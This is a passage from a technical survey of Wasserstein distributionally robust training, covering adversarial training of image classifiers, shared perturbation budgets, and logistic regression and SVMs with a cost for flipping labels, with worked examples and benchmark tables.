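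Staib and Jegelka also give a reason to expect robustness on unseen data. If the true distribution lies within $\epsilon_1$ of the training set, then by the triangle inequality a model trained with radius $\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$ is protected against pointwise attacks of size $\epsilon_2$ on the true distribution. Taken literally, this argument fails when labels are fixed. A coupling that keeps every label exists only if both distributions have the same class proportions. If the true classes are equally common, a random sample of 10,000 examples contains exactly 5,000 of each with a probability of about 0.8%. In all other cases the distance between the sample and the truth is infinite. With a finite $\kappa$ and $p = 1$, a mismatch of half a percentage point would add only $0.005\kappa$. (The problem disappears if the collectors fix the class proportions in advance, as the makers of many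 image benchmarks do.)

### Sharing the budget among examples

For a loss that changes at a bounded rate, the worst distribution in the ball has a simple form. Up to an error that shrinks like $1/n$, it moves each of the $n$ training inputs to one new position, subject to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(x_i, x_i')^p \le \epsilon^p.$$

The exact worst case may have to split one example between two positions, which is where the error comes from.

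Staib and Jegelka solve this problem approximately by replacing the loss with its linear approximation at each input. If $d$ is the largest change to any pixel, the approximate loss rises fastest when every pixel changes by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. The loss on example $i$ then rises by $g_i$ per unit of distance, where $g_i$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The adversary's best distances are proportional to $g_i^{1/(p-1)}$.

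For two images with $g_1 = 1$ and $g_2 = 3$, and with $p = 2$, the adversary moves the second image three times as far as the first ($1.34\epsilon$ versus $0.45\epsilon$) and raises the average loss by about $2.24\epsilon$. The pointwise adversary moves both images by $\epsilon$ and raises the average loss by $2\epsilon$. As $p$ grows, the exponent $1/(p-1)$ approaches zero and the two distances approach each other. In the limit, the attack is the fast gradient sign method, a standard one-step attack.

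A training set is too large to perturb as a whole at every step, so the algorithm stores a budget $\epsilon_i$ for each example, initially equal to $\epsilon$. At each step, it draws a small batch and pools the examples' budgets. It then finds the perturbed inputs that maximize the batch's loss within this pool, stores the distance each input moved as that example's new budget, and updates the model on the perturbed batch. Over many steps, vulnerable examples gain budget from the others in their batches.

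On MNIST, Staib and Jegelka trained networks with an initial budget of 0.1 and attacked them with an iterated version of the sign method at strengths up to 0.2. Ordinary training did worst. Their one-step method with $p = 2$ was competitive with the method of Sinha and colleagues, and a 15-step version did better. But one-step adversarial training was about as good as the 15-step version, and iterative adversarial training was best. The ranking was similar for attacks based on Euclidean distance.

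They suggest that the distributional algorithms may not have reached their optimum, or that the resulting models may have higher pointwise loss in exchange for protection against the stronger adversary. The second explanation is plausible because the test used the attack that iterative adversarial training prepares a model for, so the experiment could not have shown any advantage against an adversary with a shared budget. The experiment does support the theory in one respect, which is that as they raised $p$ from 2 to 7, the one-step method's results approached those of one-step adversarial training, and the individual budgets clustered around 0.1.

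### Replacing the budget with a penalty

Sinha and colleagues avoid the bookkeeping by giving up control of the radius. They fix the multiplier in the dual formula, which they call $\gamma$, and train on

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \max_{x'}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x'), y_i) - \gamma\, c_x(x_i, x')\big].$$

The maximum is easier to find when $\gamma$ is large. Suppose $c_x$ is half the squared Euclidean distance and the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient with respect to the input changes at a rate of at most $L$. Along any straight line, the second derivative of the loss is at most $L$, and the penalty subtracts $\gamma$ from it. If $\gamma > L$, the bracket is strongly concave, so it has a single peak, and gradient ascent reduces the distance to that peak by a constant factor per step. If $\gamma < L$, there may be several peaks, and gradient ascent can stop at one that isn't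 the highest.

The condition excludes networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. Their slope jumps at zero, so no finite $L$ exists. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for ReLU networks, and they use a smooth alternative, the exponential linear unit.

The drawback is that a large $\gamma$ corresponds to a small radius, and the designer learns the radius only after training, by averaging the transport costs of the adversary's moves. Staib and Jegelka also object that if the penalty depends on the largest change to any pixel, its gradient is usually zero in all but one pixel, so a few steps of gradient ascent can leave most of the image far from the worst case.

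The method certifies that, with high probability, the worst-case loss over all distributions within $\rho$ of the true one is at most the sum of $\gamma\rho$, the training objective, and an error term of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. Because changing a label has infinite cost, the certificate covers only distributions with the same class proportions as the true one. Sinha and colleagues concede that the error term may be too large for security-critical use, and their plots omit it.

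In Sinha and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the bracket was strongly concave for 98% of the training data at the chosen $\gamma$. All methods reached at least 99% accuracy on clean test images. Sinha and colleagues' method was the most robust to small attacks but did worse than the alternatives against large ones. This difference probably explains the contrast with Staib and Jegelka's ranking, because Sinha and colleagues matched the other methods to the small radius that their own method had achieved. In *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) could not get reasonable results from the method on the harder benchmarks described next.

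### Duplicating the input

By then, practitioners had moved on to training objectives that use both the clean input and the perturbed one. Bui and colleagues consider three of them. Here $x$ is the clean input, $x'$ is the perturbed input, $q(\cdot \mid x)$ gives the network's label probabilities, and $\beta$ is a weight the designer chooses.

- PGD training, named after projected gradient descent, the iterative attack it uses, minimizes $-\log q(y \mid x) - \beta \log q(y \mid x')$.
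- TRADES minimizes $-\log q(y \mid x)$ plus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the predictions at $x'$ and $x$. The label does not appear in the second term.
- MART multiplies that divergence by $1 - q(y \mid x)$, which gives more weight to examples that the network classifies with little confidence. It also adds a term to the clean loss that penalizes confidence in the most likely wrong label.

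A distribution over pairs $(x, y)$ has no room for two versions of the input. Bui and colleagues therefore copy the input, so that each example becomes a triple $(x, x, y)$, and let the adversary turn it into $(x', x'', y')$ at the cost

$$c_X(x, x') + \infty \cdot c_X(x, x'') + \infty \cdot \mathbf{1}[y \ne y'].$$

The infinite terms fix the second copy and the label, so only the first copy can move, and the loss can depend on how the two copies differ. Each of the three objectives then becomes the loss in a DRO problem.

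To recover the original methods exactly, they also make $c_X$ infinite for moves longer than $\epsilon$. Every permitted move then has $c_X(x,x') \le \epsilon$, so in the dual formula, with $g$ as the loss, $\lambda\epsilon + g(x') - \lambda c_X(x,x')$ is at least $g(x')$ for every $\lambda \ge 0$. The dual value is therefore at least the average of the pointwise maxima, and it reaches that average as $\lambda$ falls to zero. The shared budget never binds because no example can use more than its equal share.

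The new methods soften this limit by counting each unit of distance beyond $\epsilon$ as $1/\tau$ units, for a small constant $\tau$, instead of infinitely many. Training alternates between perturbing the inputs, adjusting $\lambda$ and updating the network. If the average distance of the perturbations, counted this way, is less than $\epsilon$, $\lambda$ falls and the next perturbations can go further; if it is more, $\lambda$ rises.

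On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, 77.9% of pixel changes slightly exceeded the nominal limit by the end of training, and the largest change averaged 0.034 instead of 0.031. To test whether these larger perturbations explained the method's gain in accuracy, Bui and colleagues ran ordinary PGD training with a limit of 0.034. Averaged over several attack strengths, this raised accuracy by 0.75 percentage points, compared with 3.08 for the soft limit.

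### Moving and reweighting

Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, give the adversary a second power. It first changes the weights of the training examples, at a cost that depends on how far the new weights are from equal, and then moves the inputs. If the KL divergence measures the cost of reweighting, the worst-case loss is

$$\min_{\lambda > 0}\; \Big\{\lambda\epsilon + \lambda \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N e^{L_i/\lambda}\Big)\Big\},$$

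where $L_i$ is the bracketed maximum for example $i$ in the ordinary dual formula. The adversary weights each example in proportion to $e^{L_i/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$, an example with $L_i = 2.3$ gets nine times the weight of one with $L_i = 0.1$.

Each example keeps its label, but the class proportions can change because classes with high losses gain weight. The worst-case loss can therefore exceed the entropy of the original class proportions, which is an upper bound when the adversary only moves inputs.

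The table combines the results of both papers. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Its limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.4 | 42.5 | 72.4 | 39.3 |
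| PGD training, soft limit | 86.4 | 44.8 | 73.5 | 41.9 |
| TRADES | 80.8 | 49.1 | 68.1 | 46.7 |
| TRADES, soft limit | 84.4 | 49.9 | 69.6 | 47.8 |
| TRADES, reweighting | 80.8 | 51.8 | 67.1 | 49.9 |
| MART | 81.9 | 48.2 | 68.1 | 44.8 |
| MART, soft limit | 80.1 | 49.1 | 67.5 | 48.5 |
| MART, reweighting | 81.0 | 50.6 | 65.5 | 50.2 |

Birrell and Ebrahimi report that TRADES with reweighting has higher accuracy under attack than TRADES with a soft limit, by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100, but its clean accuracy is 3.6 and 2.5 points lower. Compared with plain TRADES on CIFAR-10, reweighting adds 2.7 points under attack without lowering clean accuracy.

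Differences this small call for caution. Bui and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only 1,000 test images, so the 0.8 points that the soft limit adds to TRADES on CIFAR-10 amount to eight images. With a larger network and all 10,000 test images, the gain was 0.6 points. Birrell and Ebrahimi reran the published code for PGD training with a soft limit on CIFAR-10 and got 48.4% under attack and 81.7% on clean images, compared with the 44.8% and 86.4% that Bui and colleagues reported. The 3.6-point gap under attack between two runs of the same method is larger than any gain from reweighting on CIFAR-10.

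### Attacks that share a budget

All of these benchmark results come from attacks with a separate limit for each image. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, note that even training methods motivated by a distributional adversary had been tested against a pointwise one. They built an attack that divides a shared budget with $p = 2$ among the test images, using the same first-order rule as in the two-image example above.

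The strength of the attack depended heavily on the choice of loss. Cross-entropy keeps rising after an image is misclassified, so an attack that follows it wastes budget on images that already count as errors. Bai and colleagues use a loss that is zero for misclassified images, which leaves more of the budget for images that are still classified correctly. They tested leading networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, at a limit of 8/255. Average accuracy was 57.66% under AutoAttack and 45.46% under the shared budget. When the shared-budget attack used cross-entropy instead, accuracy was 61.32%, so it looked weaker than AutoAttack even though its adversary is stronger in theory.

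Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, then trained networks against this attack. They replaced the per-image limit in TRADES with a shared budget and continued training five RobustBench networks for at most 20 passes through the original CIFAR-10 images. Dividing the budget correctly requires the gradients of the whole training set, which change after every update. They estimated the overall gradient size from a random tenth of the data instead, and gave each batch a share in proportion to its own gradients.

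| Data behind the original network | Clean accuracy | Limit per image | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (TRADES, 2019) | 84.9 → 83.7 | 57.1 → 60.0 | 43.0 → 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 only (2024) | 86.5 → 85.4 | 60.1 → 62.1 | 43.8 → 53.4 |
| Additional photographs | 89.5 → 85.9 | 66.4 → 63.4 | 51.0 → 52.1 |
| 20 million synthetic images, 200 passes | 92.2 → 88.9 | 70.9 → 68.7 | 53.2 → 58.0 |
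| 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 passes | 92.4 → 91.5 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 52.1 → 55.9 |

Accuracy under the shared budget rose for every network, by 1.15 to 9.66 points. Accuracy under the per-image limit rose for the two networks previously trained only on CIFAR-10 and fell for the other three, and clean accuracy fell for all five. The paper attributes the drops to the small dataset used for the extra training, which seems likely but is untested. The evaluation used nearly the same attack as the training, so the improvement might be smaller under a different attack with a shared budget.

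### When the perturbation changes the true class

Keeping the recorded label is a mistake if the perturbation has changed what the input shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) use the term "invariance-based adversarial examples" for small changes that alter an input's true class but not the model's prediction. They constructed perturbations that changed the class according to human labellers, even though leading models were robust to them, in some cases provably. They also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples reduce accuracy on invariance-based ones.

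A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the true label is $+1$ for inputs above zero and $-1$ for inputs below, and the training data contain negative examples only at $-0.1$ and positive examples only at $0.5$. Ordinary training can place the threshold anywhere between them, including at the correct value, zero. Adversarial training with $\epsilon = 0.25$ requires the label $-1$ at every input up to 0.15 and $+1$ from 0.25 upwards. A threshold of 0.2 meets both requirements, so its adversarial error is zero, but it misclassifies every input between 0 and 0.2. The correct threshold fails on all the negative examples, because the adversary can move them to 0.05, where the training objective counts the correct label, $+1$, as an error.

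The problem arises because the training data leave a wider gap between the classes than the true boundary requires. Tramèr and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They trace excessive invariance to "overly-robust" features in standard datasets. These features still predict the recorded label after perturbations large enough to change the true label.

A finite label-flipping cost does not fix this. The adversary can then also produce the correct pair $(0.05, +1)$, but it can still produce the incorrect pair $(0.05, -1)$ at a lower transport cost. A pessimistic learner must guard against both, which makes it less confident near the boundary but gives it no reason to prefer the correct label. To remove the incorrect pair, the designer would have to reduce $\epsilon$ or make the transport cost depend on the true boundary, which is usually unknown.

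If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a perturbation limit of 0.5 lets the adversary turn every image into the same uniform grey. Bui and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with a limit of 0.3 and tested them at 0.4, where the soft limit raised the accuracy of TRADES from 0.6% to 94.5%. It is unclear how much of this stability is desirable, because 0.4 is close to the limit at which the adversary can remove all evidence about the digit.

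A budget shared across images lets the adversary change a few of them completely. No two images differ by more than 1 in any pixel, so with $p = 2$ and a radius of 0.1, as in Staib and Jegelka's experiment, the adversary can replace 1% of the training images with any others and keep the original labels. For example, it can turn a 3 into a perfect 7 that is still labelled 3. This is effectively label noise, even though the adversary cannot change the labels. At the radius of 8/255 used for CIFAR-10, it can replace 0.1% of the images.

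Sinha and colleagues weakened the penalty for altering a handwritten 8 until each network misclassified it. Their own network classified the altered image as a 3, and they describe its mistakes as reasonable to the human eye. They present this as a strength, since an attack has to change the digit itself to fool the network. But training with a penalty that weak would teach the network to call such images 8s, because the label is held fixed.

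The recorded label may also be wrong before any perturbation. If two nearly identical photographs are less than $\epsilon$ apart and an annotator has mislabelled one of them, an ordinary network can in principle fit both labels and reach a loss of zero. Under adversarial training, the adversary can replace each photograph with the other, so the network does best by giving both labels a probability of one half, for an average loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. TRADES does not apply the label to the perturbed input, but it penalizes different predictions for the two photographs, which leads to almost the same result. With the usual weight of $\beta = 6$, the best network gives each photograph's recorded label a probability of only about 0.52.

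## Logistic regression with a cost for flipping a label

Logistic regression is a linear classifier trained with the logloss. The adversary's best move against it has an exact formula, even when the adversary may flip labels as well as move inputs. For a neural network, training algorithms can only approximate that move. In 2015, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues used the formula to write the whole training problem for logistic regression as a convex program, which standard software can solve to a global optimum.

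### Deriving the program

In the dual formula, the adversary treats each example separately and maximizes the loss minus $\lambda$ times the transport cost. Suppose first that it keeps the label. Moving the input by a distance $r$ lowers the margin by at most $r\|w\|_*$, where the dual norm $\|w\|_*$ is the largest change in the score per unit of distance. The logloss rises by less than 1 for each unit that the margin falls, so the move adds less than $r\|w\|_*$ to the loss and $\lambda r$ to the penalty. If $\lambda \ge \|w\|_*$, every move adds more to the penalty than to the loss, so the adversary leaves the input alone. If $\lambda$ is smaller, the adversary can make the difference between the loss and the penalty arbitrarily large by moving the input far enough, because the slope of the logloss approaches 1 as the margin falls. The minimization over $\lambda$ therefore rules out such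 values.

The same argument holds after a flip, which turns the margin $m_i = y_i\langle w, x_i\rangle$ into $-m_i$ and adds a penalty of $\lambda\kappa$. With $\ell(m) = \log(1+e^{-m})$, the training problem is therefore

$$\min_{w,\;\lambda \ge \|w\|_*} \; \lambda\epsilon + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \max\big\{\ell(m_i),\; \ell(-m_i) - \lambda\kappa\big\}.$$

For the logloss, $\ell(-m) - \ell(m) = m$ exactly, so a flip raises the loss by the margin. The objective then splits into three parts:

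$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(m_i) \;+\; \lambda\epsilon \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \max(0,\; m_i - \lambda\kappa).$$

If $\kappa$ is infinite, the last part vanishes and the best $\lambda$ is the smallest one allowed, $\|w\|_*$. The objective is then the average logloss plus $\epsilon\|w\|_*$, which is norm-regularized logistic regression, a standard remedy for overfitting. The radius $\epsilon$ is the penalty's coefficient, and the distance between inputs determines the penalty's form. If the distance is Euclidean, the penalty is the Euclidean length of $w$. If the distance is the largest change to any single feature, the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, as in the lasso, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero.

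The adversary can raise the loss by nearly $\epsilon\|w\|_*$, even though leaving every input in place is optimal at the best $\lambda$, because no distribution in the ball attains the worst-case loss. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* constructs distributions that approach this loss by moving a vanishing share of one example ever further away. For instance, with $\|w\|_* = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, moving a probability of 0.001 by a distance of 100 raises the expected loss by nearly 0.1.

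### Four examples

Take four equally weighted examples with margins 0.5, 1, 3 and 6, and let $\|w\|_* = 1$, $\kappa = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. Their average logloss is 0.21. With labels fixed, the penalty is $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, for a worst-case loss of 0.31. With flips allowed, it depends on $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | $\lambda\epsilon$ | Average of $\max(0, m - 2\lambda)$ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
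| 1 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

The minimum is 0.3, at $\lambda = 3$, so the worst-case loss is 0.51. Working out the adversary's best attack directly gives the same result. Flipping the label of an example with margin $m$ raises the loss by $m$ at a cost of 2, so the gain per unit of budget is 0.25, 0.5, 1.5 and 3 for the four examples. Moving inputs gains at most 1 per unit. The adversary therefore spends the entire budget on the example with margin 6. It flips the label on probability mass $0.1/2 = 0.05$, a fifth of that example's mass, which raises the expected loss by $0.05 \times 6 = 0.3$.

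In general, flipping a label is better for the adversary than moving the input when $m/\kappa > \|w\|_*$. For a correctly classified input, $m/\|w\|_*$ is the distance to the decision boundary, so the condition holds when the input is further than $\kappa$ from the boundary. The adversary flips the most distant example first and works inwards. It can flip at most a share $\epsilon/\kappa$ of the total probability, and it uses any remaining budget to move inputs.

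A finite $\kappa$ has no effect if every input is within $\kappa$ of the boundary. The score here has no constant term, so the boundary passes through zero and an input's distance from the boundary is at most its norm. Setting $\kappa$ above the largest input norm therefore gives ordinary regularization.

The extra term also changes which margins are best. Under the plain logloss, a larger margin is always better, although the benefit soon becomes tiny. Raising the largest margin from 6 to 7 lowers that example's loss by only 0.0016. With flips allowed, the same change raises the penalty from 0.30 to 0.35, so the worst-case loss increases. For a given $\lambda$, an example's contribution to the objective falls until its margin reaches $\lambda\kappa$ and then rises almost in a straight line, so there is no benefit in making the classifier more confident than that about any training example.

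### The adversary's target under zero-one loss

As in the earlier ten-example calculation, an adversary facing the zero-one loss makes a correct example wrong in the cheaper of two ways: moving the input to the boundary, a distance of $d_i = m_i/\|w\|_*$, or flipping the label for $\kappa$. In the dual formula, an example that is already wrong contributes 1, and a correct one contributes

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - \lambda\min(d_i, \kappa)\big).$$

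The linear program that Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give for the worst-case error rate reduces to this expression. The adversary's cost for each correct example is therefore $\min(d_i, \kappa)$ per unit of probability, so increasing $d_i$ beyond $\kappa$ does not lower a classifier's worst-case error rate.

For the four examples, whose distances equal their margins because $\|w\|_* = 1$, the costs are 0.5, 1, 2 and 2. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary moves a probability of $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ from the first example, which has the lowest cost, to the boundary. The worst-case error rate is therefore 20%, with or without label flips. Flips increase this rate only when the radius exceeds 0.375, which is enough to misclassify the two nearest examples. The adversary can misclassify all four at a radius of 1.375 with flips and 2.625 without them.

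With the same ball and the same classifier, the logloss adversary attacks the example furthest from the boundary, while the zero-one adversary attacks the one nearest to it. Training against label flips under the logloss mainly protects a model against large losses from confident mistakes, and may not reduce the number of mistakes.

Taking the minimum over the ball instead of the maximum gives a best-case error rate. If the radius is large enough, the best-case and worst-case rates form a confidence interval for the true rate. On the Ionosphere dataset, where the task is to classify radar returns, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues needed a radius of about 0.05 for 95% confidence. The resulting interval, from 0 to 19%, is valid but too wide to help much in choosing between classifiers.

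### The 2015 experiments

Their first simulation had ten features and $\kappa = 1$. With 10, 100 and 1,000 training examples, the worst-case loss was an upper bound on the test loss in 95% of runs when the radius was about 0.2, 0.02 and 0.003 respectively. The adversary can flip at most the radius times the number of examples divided by $\kappa$, which is two or three training labels in each case. Test accuracy rose with the radius up to about these values and then fell. In a second simulation, radii of 0.1 or more drove the weights to approximately zero, so the classifier gave each label a probability of about one half.

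On real data, they compared plain logistic regression, the regularized version ($\kappa = \infty$) and the robust version with $\kappa = 1$. They measured distance between inputs as the sum of absolute changes in the features. For MNIST, they drew 1,000 training images at random and tested on the full test set. For the other three datasets, they trained on 60% of the data. The tail loss in the table is the average logloss over the worst test examples, though the paper does not state what share this covers. All figures are averages over 100 trials, and accuracy is in percent.

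| Dataset | Accuracy: plain | Regularized | Robust | Tail loss: plain | Regularized | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 84.8 | 86.1 | 87.0 | 10.5 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Thoracic Surgery | 82.7 | 83.1 | 83.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Breast Cancer | 94.4 | 95.5 | 95.8 | 20.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| MNIST, 1 vs 7 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 3.9 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| MNIST, 4 vs 9 | 93.7 | 94.6 | 95.1 | 8.7 | 1.45 | 1.09 |
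| MNIST, 5 vs 6 | 94.9 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 14.1 | 1.35 | 0.84 |

The robust version performed best on both measures for every dataset. It gained 0.3 to 1.0 points of accuracy over regularized regression, about as much as regularization had gained over plain regression. It also reduced the tail loss by 4% to 43%. This fits the theory, in which label flips penalize confidence. A test example with a margin of −10 has a loss of 10, so a few confident mistakes account for most of the tail loss.

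### Is label uncertainty the reason?

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues attribute the advantage to the robust model, which "accounts for uncertainty in the label", while the regularized one does not. This correctly describes the two objectives, but it is doubtful as a causal explanation of the results, because the experiments do not vary the reliability of the labels. The paper reports no added label noise and no comparison between clean and noisy versions of the same data.

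A simpler explanation is that the robust model has stronger and more flexible regularization. At any given radius, its objective is at least as large as that of the regularized model, because the adversary has more options. The paper's curves for the Ionosphere data show the robust model performing better at all sufficiently small radii, where ordinary regularization is probably too weak. The paper does not explain how the radii behind the table were chosen, so it is unclear whether the regularized model was tested at its best radius. The form of the penalty also matters. With the paper's distance, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, so ordinary regularization does not directly penalize the other weights. The flipping term penalizes large margins regardless of which weights produce them.

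The scale of $\kappa$ is also hard to reconcile with its interpretation as trust in the labels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a $\kappa$ of 1 means that flipping an image's label costs as much as turning a single pixel from black to white, and people trust MNIST labels more than that. However, the radius keeps the number of flips small. The classifier for the Ionosphere interval was trained at a radius of 0.003, so the adversary could flip at most 0.3% of the labels. The training set has about 210 examples (60% of 351), so this is less than one example. Such an adversary can penalize the single largest margin in the training set.

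A direct test would be to flip a known share of the training labels, tune both models equally well, and check whether the robust model's advantage grows with that share. If the advantage is just as large on clean labels, better regularization is the more likely cause.

### Support vector machines and other losses

In *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues extend the theorem to any convex loss $L$ of the margin whose slope is bounded. The program stays the same, except that $\lambda$ must be at least $\|w\|_*$ times the steepest slope of $L$. Their main example is the support vector machine, which uses the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - m)$. This loss is zero once the margin reaches 1.

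Flips are more harmful under the hinge loss than under the logloss. For a margin $m$ above 1, a flip raises the hinge loss from 0 to $1 + m$, while it raises the logloss by only $m$. In the four-example calculation, flipping labels with a total probability of 0.05 at margin 6 adds $0.05 \times 7 = 0.35$ to the expected hinge loss. Flipping a label and moving an input are equally good for the adversary at a margin of 1, and flipping is better above that. Under the logloss, the two tie at a margin of 2.

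The hinge loss has a further advantage when inputs are bounded, as pixel values are. The adversary then cannot move a small amount of probability arbitrarily far away, so the worst case is less extreme. With these bounds included, the problem remains a finite convex program for piecewise linear losses such as the hinge loss. It becomes intractable for the logloss, according to the same paper, although there is a decomposition algorithm for it.

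Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues trained a support vector machine to tell 3s from 8s. With pixel values bounded, they could compute its worst-case distribution, which they did for ten training images at radii from 0 to 1. The program allows the adversary to split each image into four versions, two for each label, but in every case the adversary put all the probability on one. At $\kappa = \infty$, each altered image keeps its label, and the changes become more severe as the radius grows. At $\kappa = 0$, the adversary can also flip any label without penalty.

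If a classifier correctly recognizes a 3, an adversary who can't change labels raises the loss by making the image look less like a 3 to that classifier. An adversary who has already relabelled the image as an 8 raises the loss by making it look more like a 3. So only the first adversary creates images near the boundary, while the second creates clear 3s labelled as 8s.

### How to choose $\kappa$

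Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues tested $\kappa$ values of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and infinity on three pairs of similar MNIST digits, using 500 training images and about 12,000 test images per trial. They now measured distance by the largest change to any pixel. Setting $\kappa = 0.25$ gave the highest test accuracy at every radius, and accuracy fell significantly on either side. Its peak accuracy was only slightly higher than with $\kappa = \infty$, but accuracy stayed near the peak over a much wider range of radii, so an imprecise choice of radius would reduce accuracy less.

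In practice, the best value can't be chosen using the test data, so they then chose both parameters by cross-validation, which trains on part of the training data, measures accuracy on the rest, repeats with different splits and keeps the best setting. They also used kernels, which let a linear method learn curved boundaries. The gains over regularized support vector machines depended strongly on the kernel. Accuracy on 3 vs 8 rose from 95.2% to 97.0% with polynomial kernels, but no pair gained more than 0.2 points with Gaussian kernels, which did best overall.

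On ten smaller datasets they measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. They describe the robust version as better "consistently across all datasets", but in their table it scored higher in 24 of the 30 comparisons (ten datasets with three distances each), tied in one and scored lower in five. The average gain was 0.7 points when the distance was the largest change to any feature, 0.5 for the sum of changes and 0.2 for Euclidean distance.

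In an image task with 20 object categories, the mean score rose from 69.9 to 70.7, but four categories account for almost all of the gain and most of the others hardly changed. The search included $\kappa = \infty$, which gives ordinary regularization, so cross-validation could choose that wherever allowing flips did not help.

Cross-validation finds the $\kappa$ that predicts best on held-out data from the same source. This gives little information about how reliable the labels are, because the held-out labels contain the same kinds of error, and none about how the labels will shift after deployment. The selected values are also hard to compare. When $\kappa$ is 0.25 and distance is the largest pixel change, flipping a label counts as much as changing every pixel by a quarter of its range, whereas with the earlier paper's value of 1, it counts as much as changing one pixel completely.

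A designer who has a view on how many labels may be wrong could instead choose $\kappa$ using the ratio $\epsilon/\kappa$, which is the largest share of labels that the adversary can flip. For protection against flips of up to 5% of the labels at a radius of 0.1, the designer would set $\kappa = 2$. Keeping $\kappa$ fixed becomes a problem if the radius shrinks as the dataset grows. In a synthetic experiment with fixed labels, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues found that the radius chosen by cross-validation shrank approximately as $1/\sqrt{N}$. At that rate, with $\kappa$ fixed, a hundred times as much data reduces the share of labels that the adversary can flip to a tenth of its previous value. That makes sense for sampling error, which averages out, but hurried annotators make mistakes at the same rate however many examples they label. To keep the share constant, $\kappa$ would have to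 shrink in proportion to the radius.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim, in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object more generally to tuning by expected loss. They argue that a robust solution is not guaranteed to lower expected loss on new data, and that any improvement is likely to be small. They propose plotting expected loss against worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which the worst-case loss rises as the radius grows from zero, and choosing a point on that curve. For logistic regression with label flips, the program above implies that this sensitivity is the larger of $\|w\|_*$ and the largest margin divided by $\kappa$. In the four-example case it is $6/2 = 3$. A designer could then see how much the average loss rises with each reduction in the largest margin, which cross-validation does not show.

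### Adding attacks on the inputs

The Wasserstein ball limits average movement, so it does not guarantee protection when an attacker can alter every input slightly after deployment. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (Selvi et al., 2024) combines two adversaries. The first chooses a distribution from the ball, and the second then moves each input drawn from it by up to $\alpha$. The paper shows that the combined problem still has a tractable convex form.

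Because the model is linear, the second adversary lowers every margin by $\alpha\|w\|_*$, whichever label the first one has chosen. The loss is $\ell(m_i - \alpha\|w\|_*)$ if the label stays the same and $\ell(-m_i - \alpha\|w\|_*)$ if it is flipped. Both are convex in the weights, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. The two attacks reinforce each other. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\|w\|_* = 1$, flipping the label of an example with margin 3 raises its loss by 3.45, compared with 3 without the second adversary.

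Two adversaries can make the classifier very cautious. To counter this, Selvi and colleagues use an auxiliary dataset, which may be synthetic or come from a related source. They draw a second ball around it and keep only the distributions that lie in both balls. If the true distribution is close to both datasets, the intersection still contains it but leaves out many harmful alternatives. When the auxiliary labels are reliable, the intersection can also rule out label flips that the first ball allowed. The method depends on a good estimate of the distance between the auxiliary data and the true distribution, because a second ball that is too small can exclude it.

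### Faster algorithms

General-purpose solvers become slow when the program has tens of thousands of examples. When $\kappa = \infty$, many fast methods for regularized regression can be used instead. A finite $\kappa$ adds the flipping term, which has a kink at $m_i = \lambda\kappa$ for every example, and the weights affect all the kinks at once. Li, Huang and So address this in *A First-Order Algorithmic Framework for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*.

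Their method fixes $\lambda$, finds the best weights and then adjusts $\lambda$. To find the weights, it treats each margin as a separate variable that must eventually match the weights. It alternates between updating the weights, which is a least-squares problem with bounds, and updating the margins one at a time, which makes each kink easy to handle. A third step penalizes any remaining mismatch.

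The search over $\lambda$ is short because the best value is at most $0.2785/\epsilon$. Multiplying the optimal weights and $\lambda$ by a common factor slightly below 1 cannot lower the objective. This scaling reduces $\lambda\epsilon$ and the flipping term by the same proportion, so the logloss must rise by at least as much as those two terms fall. The logloss rises at a rate equal to the average of $m_i/(1+e^{m_i})$, which never exceeds 0.2785.

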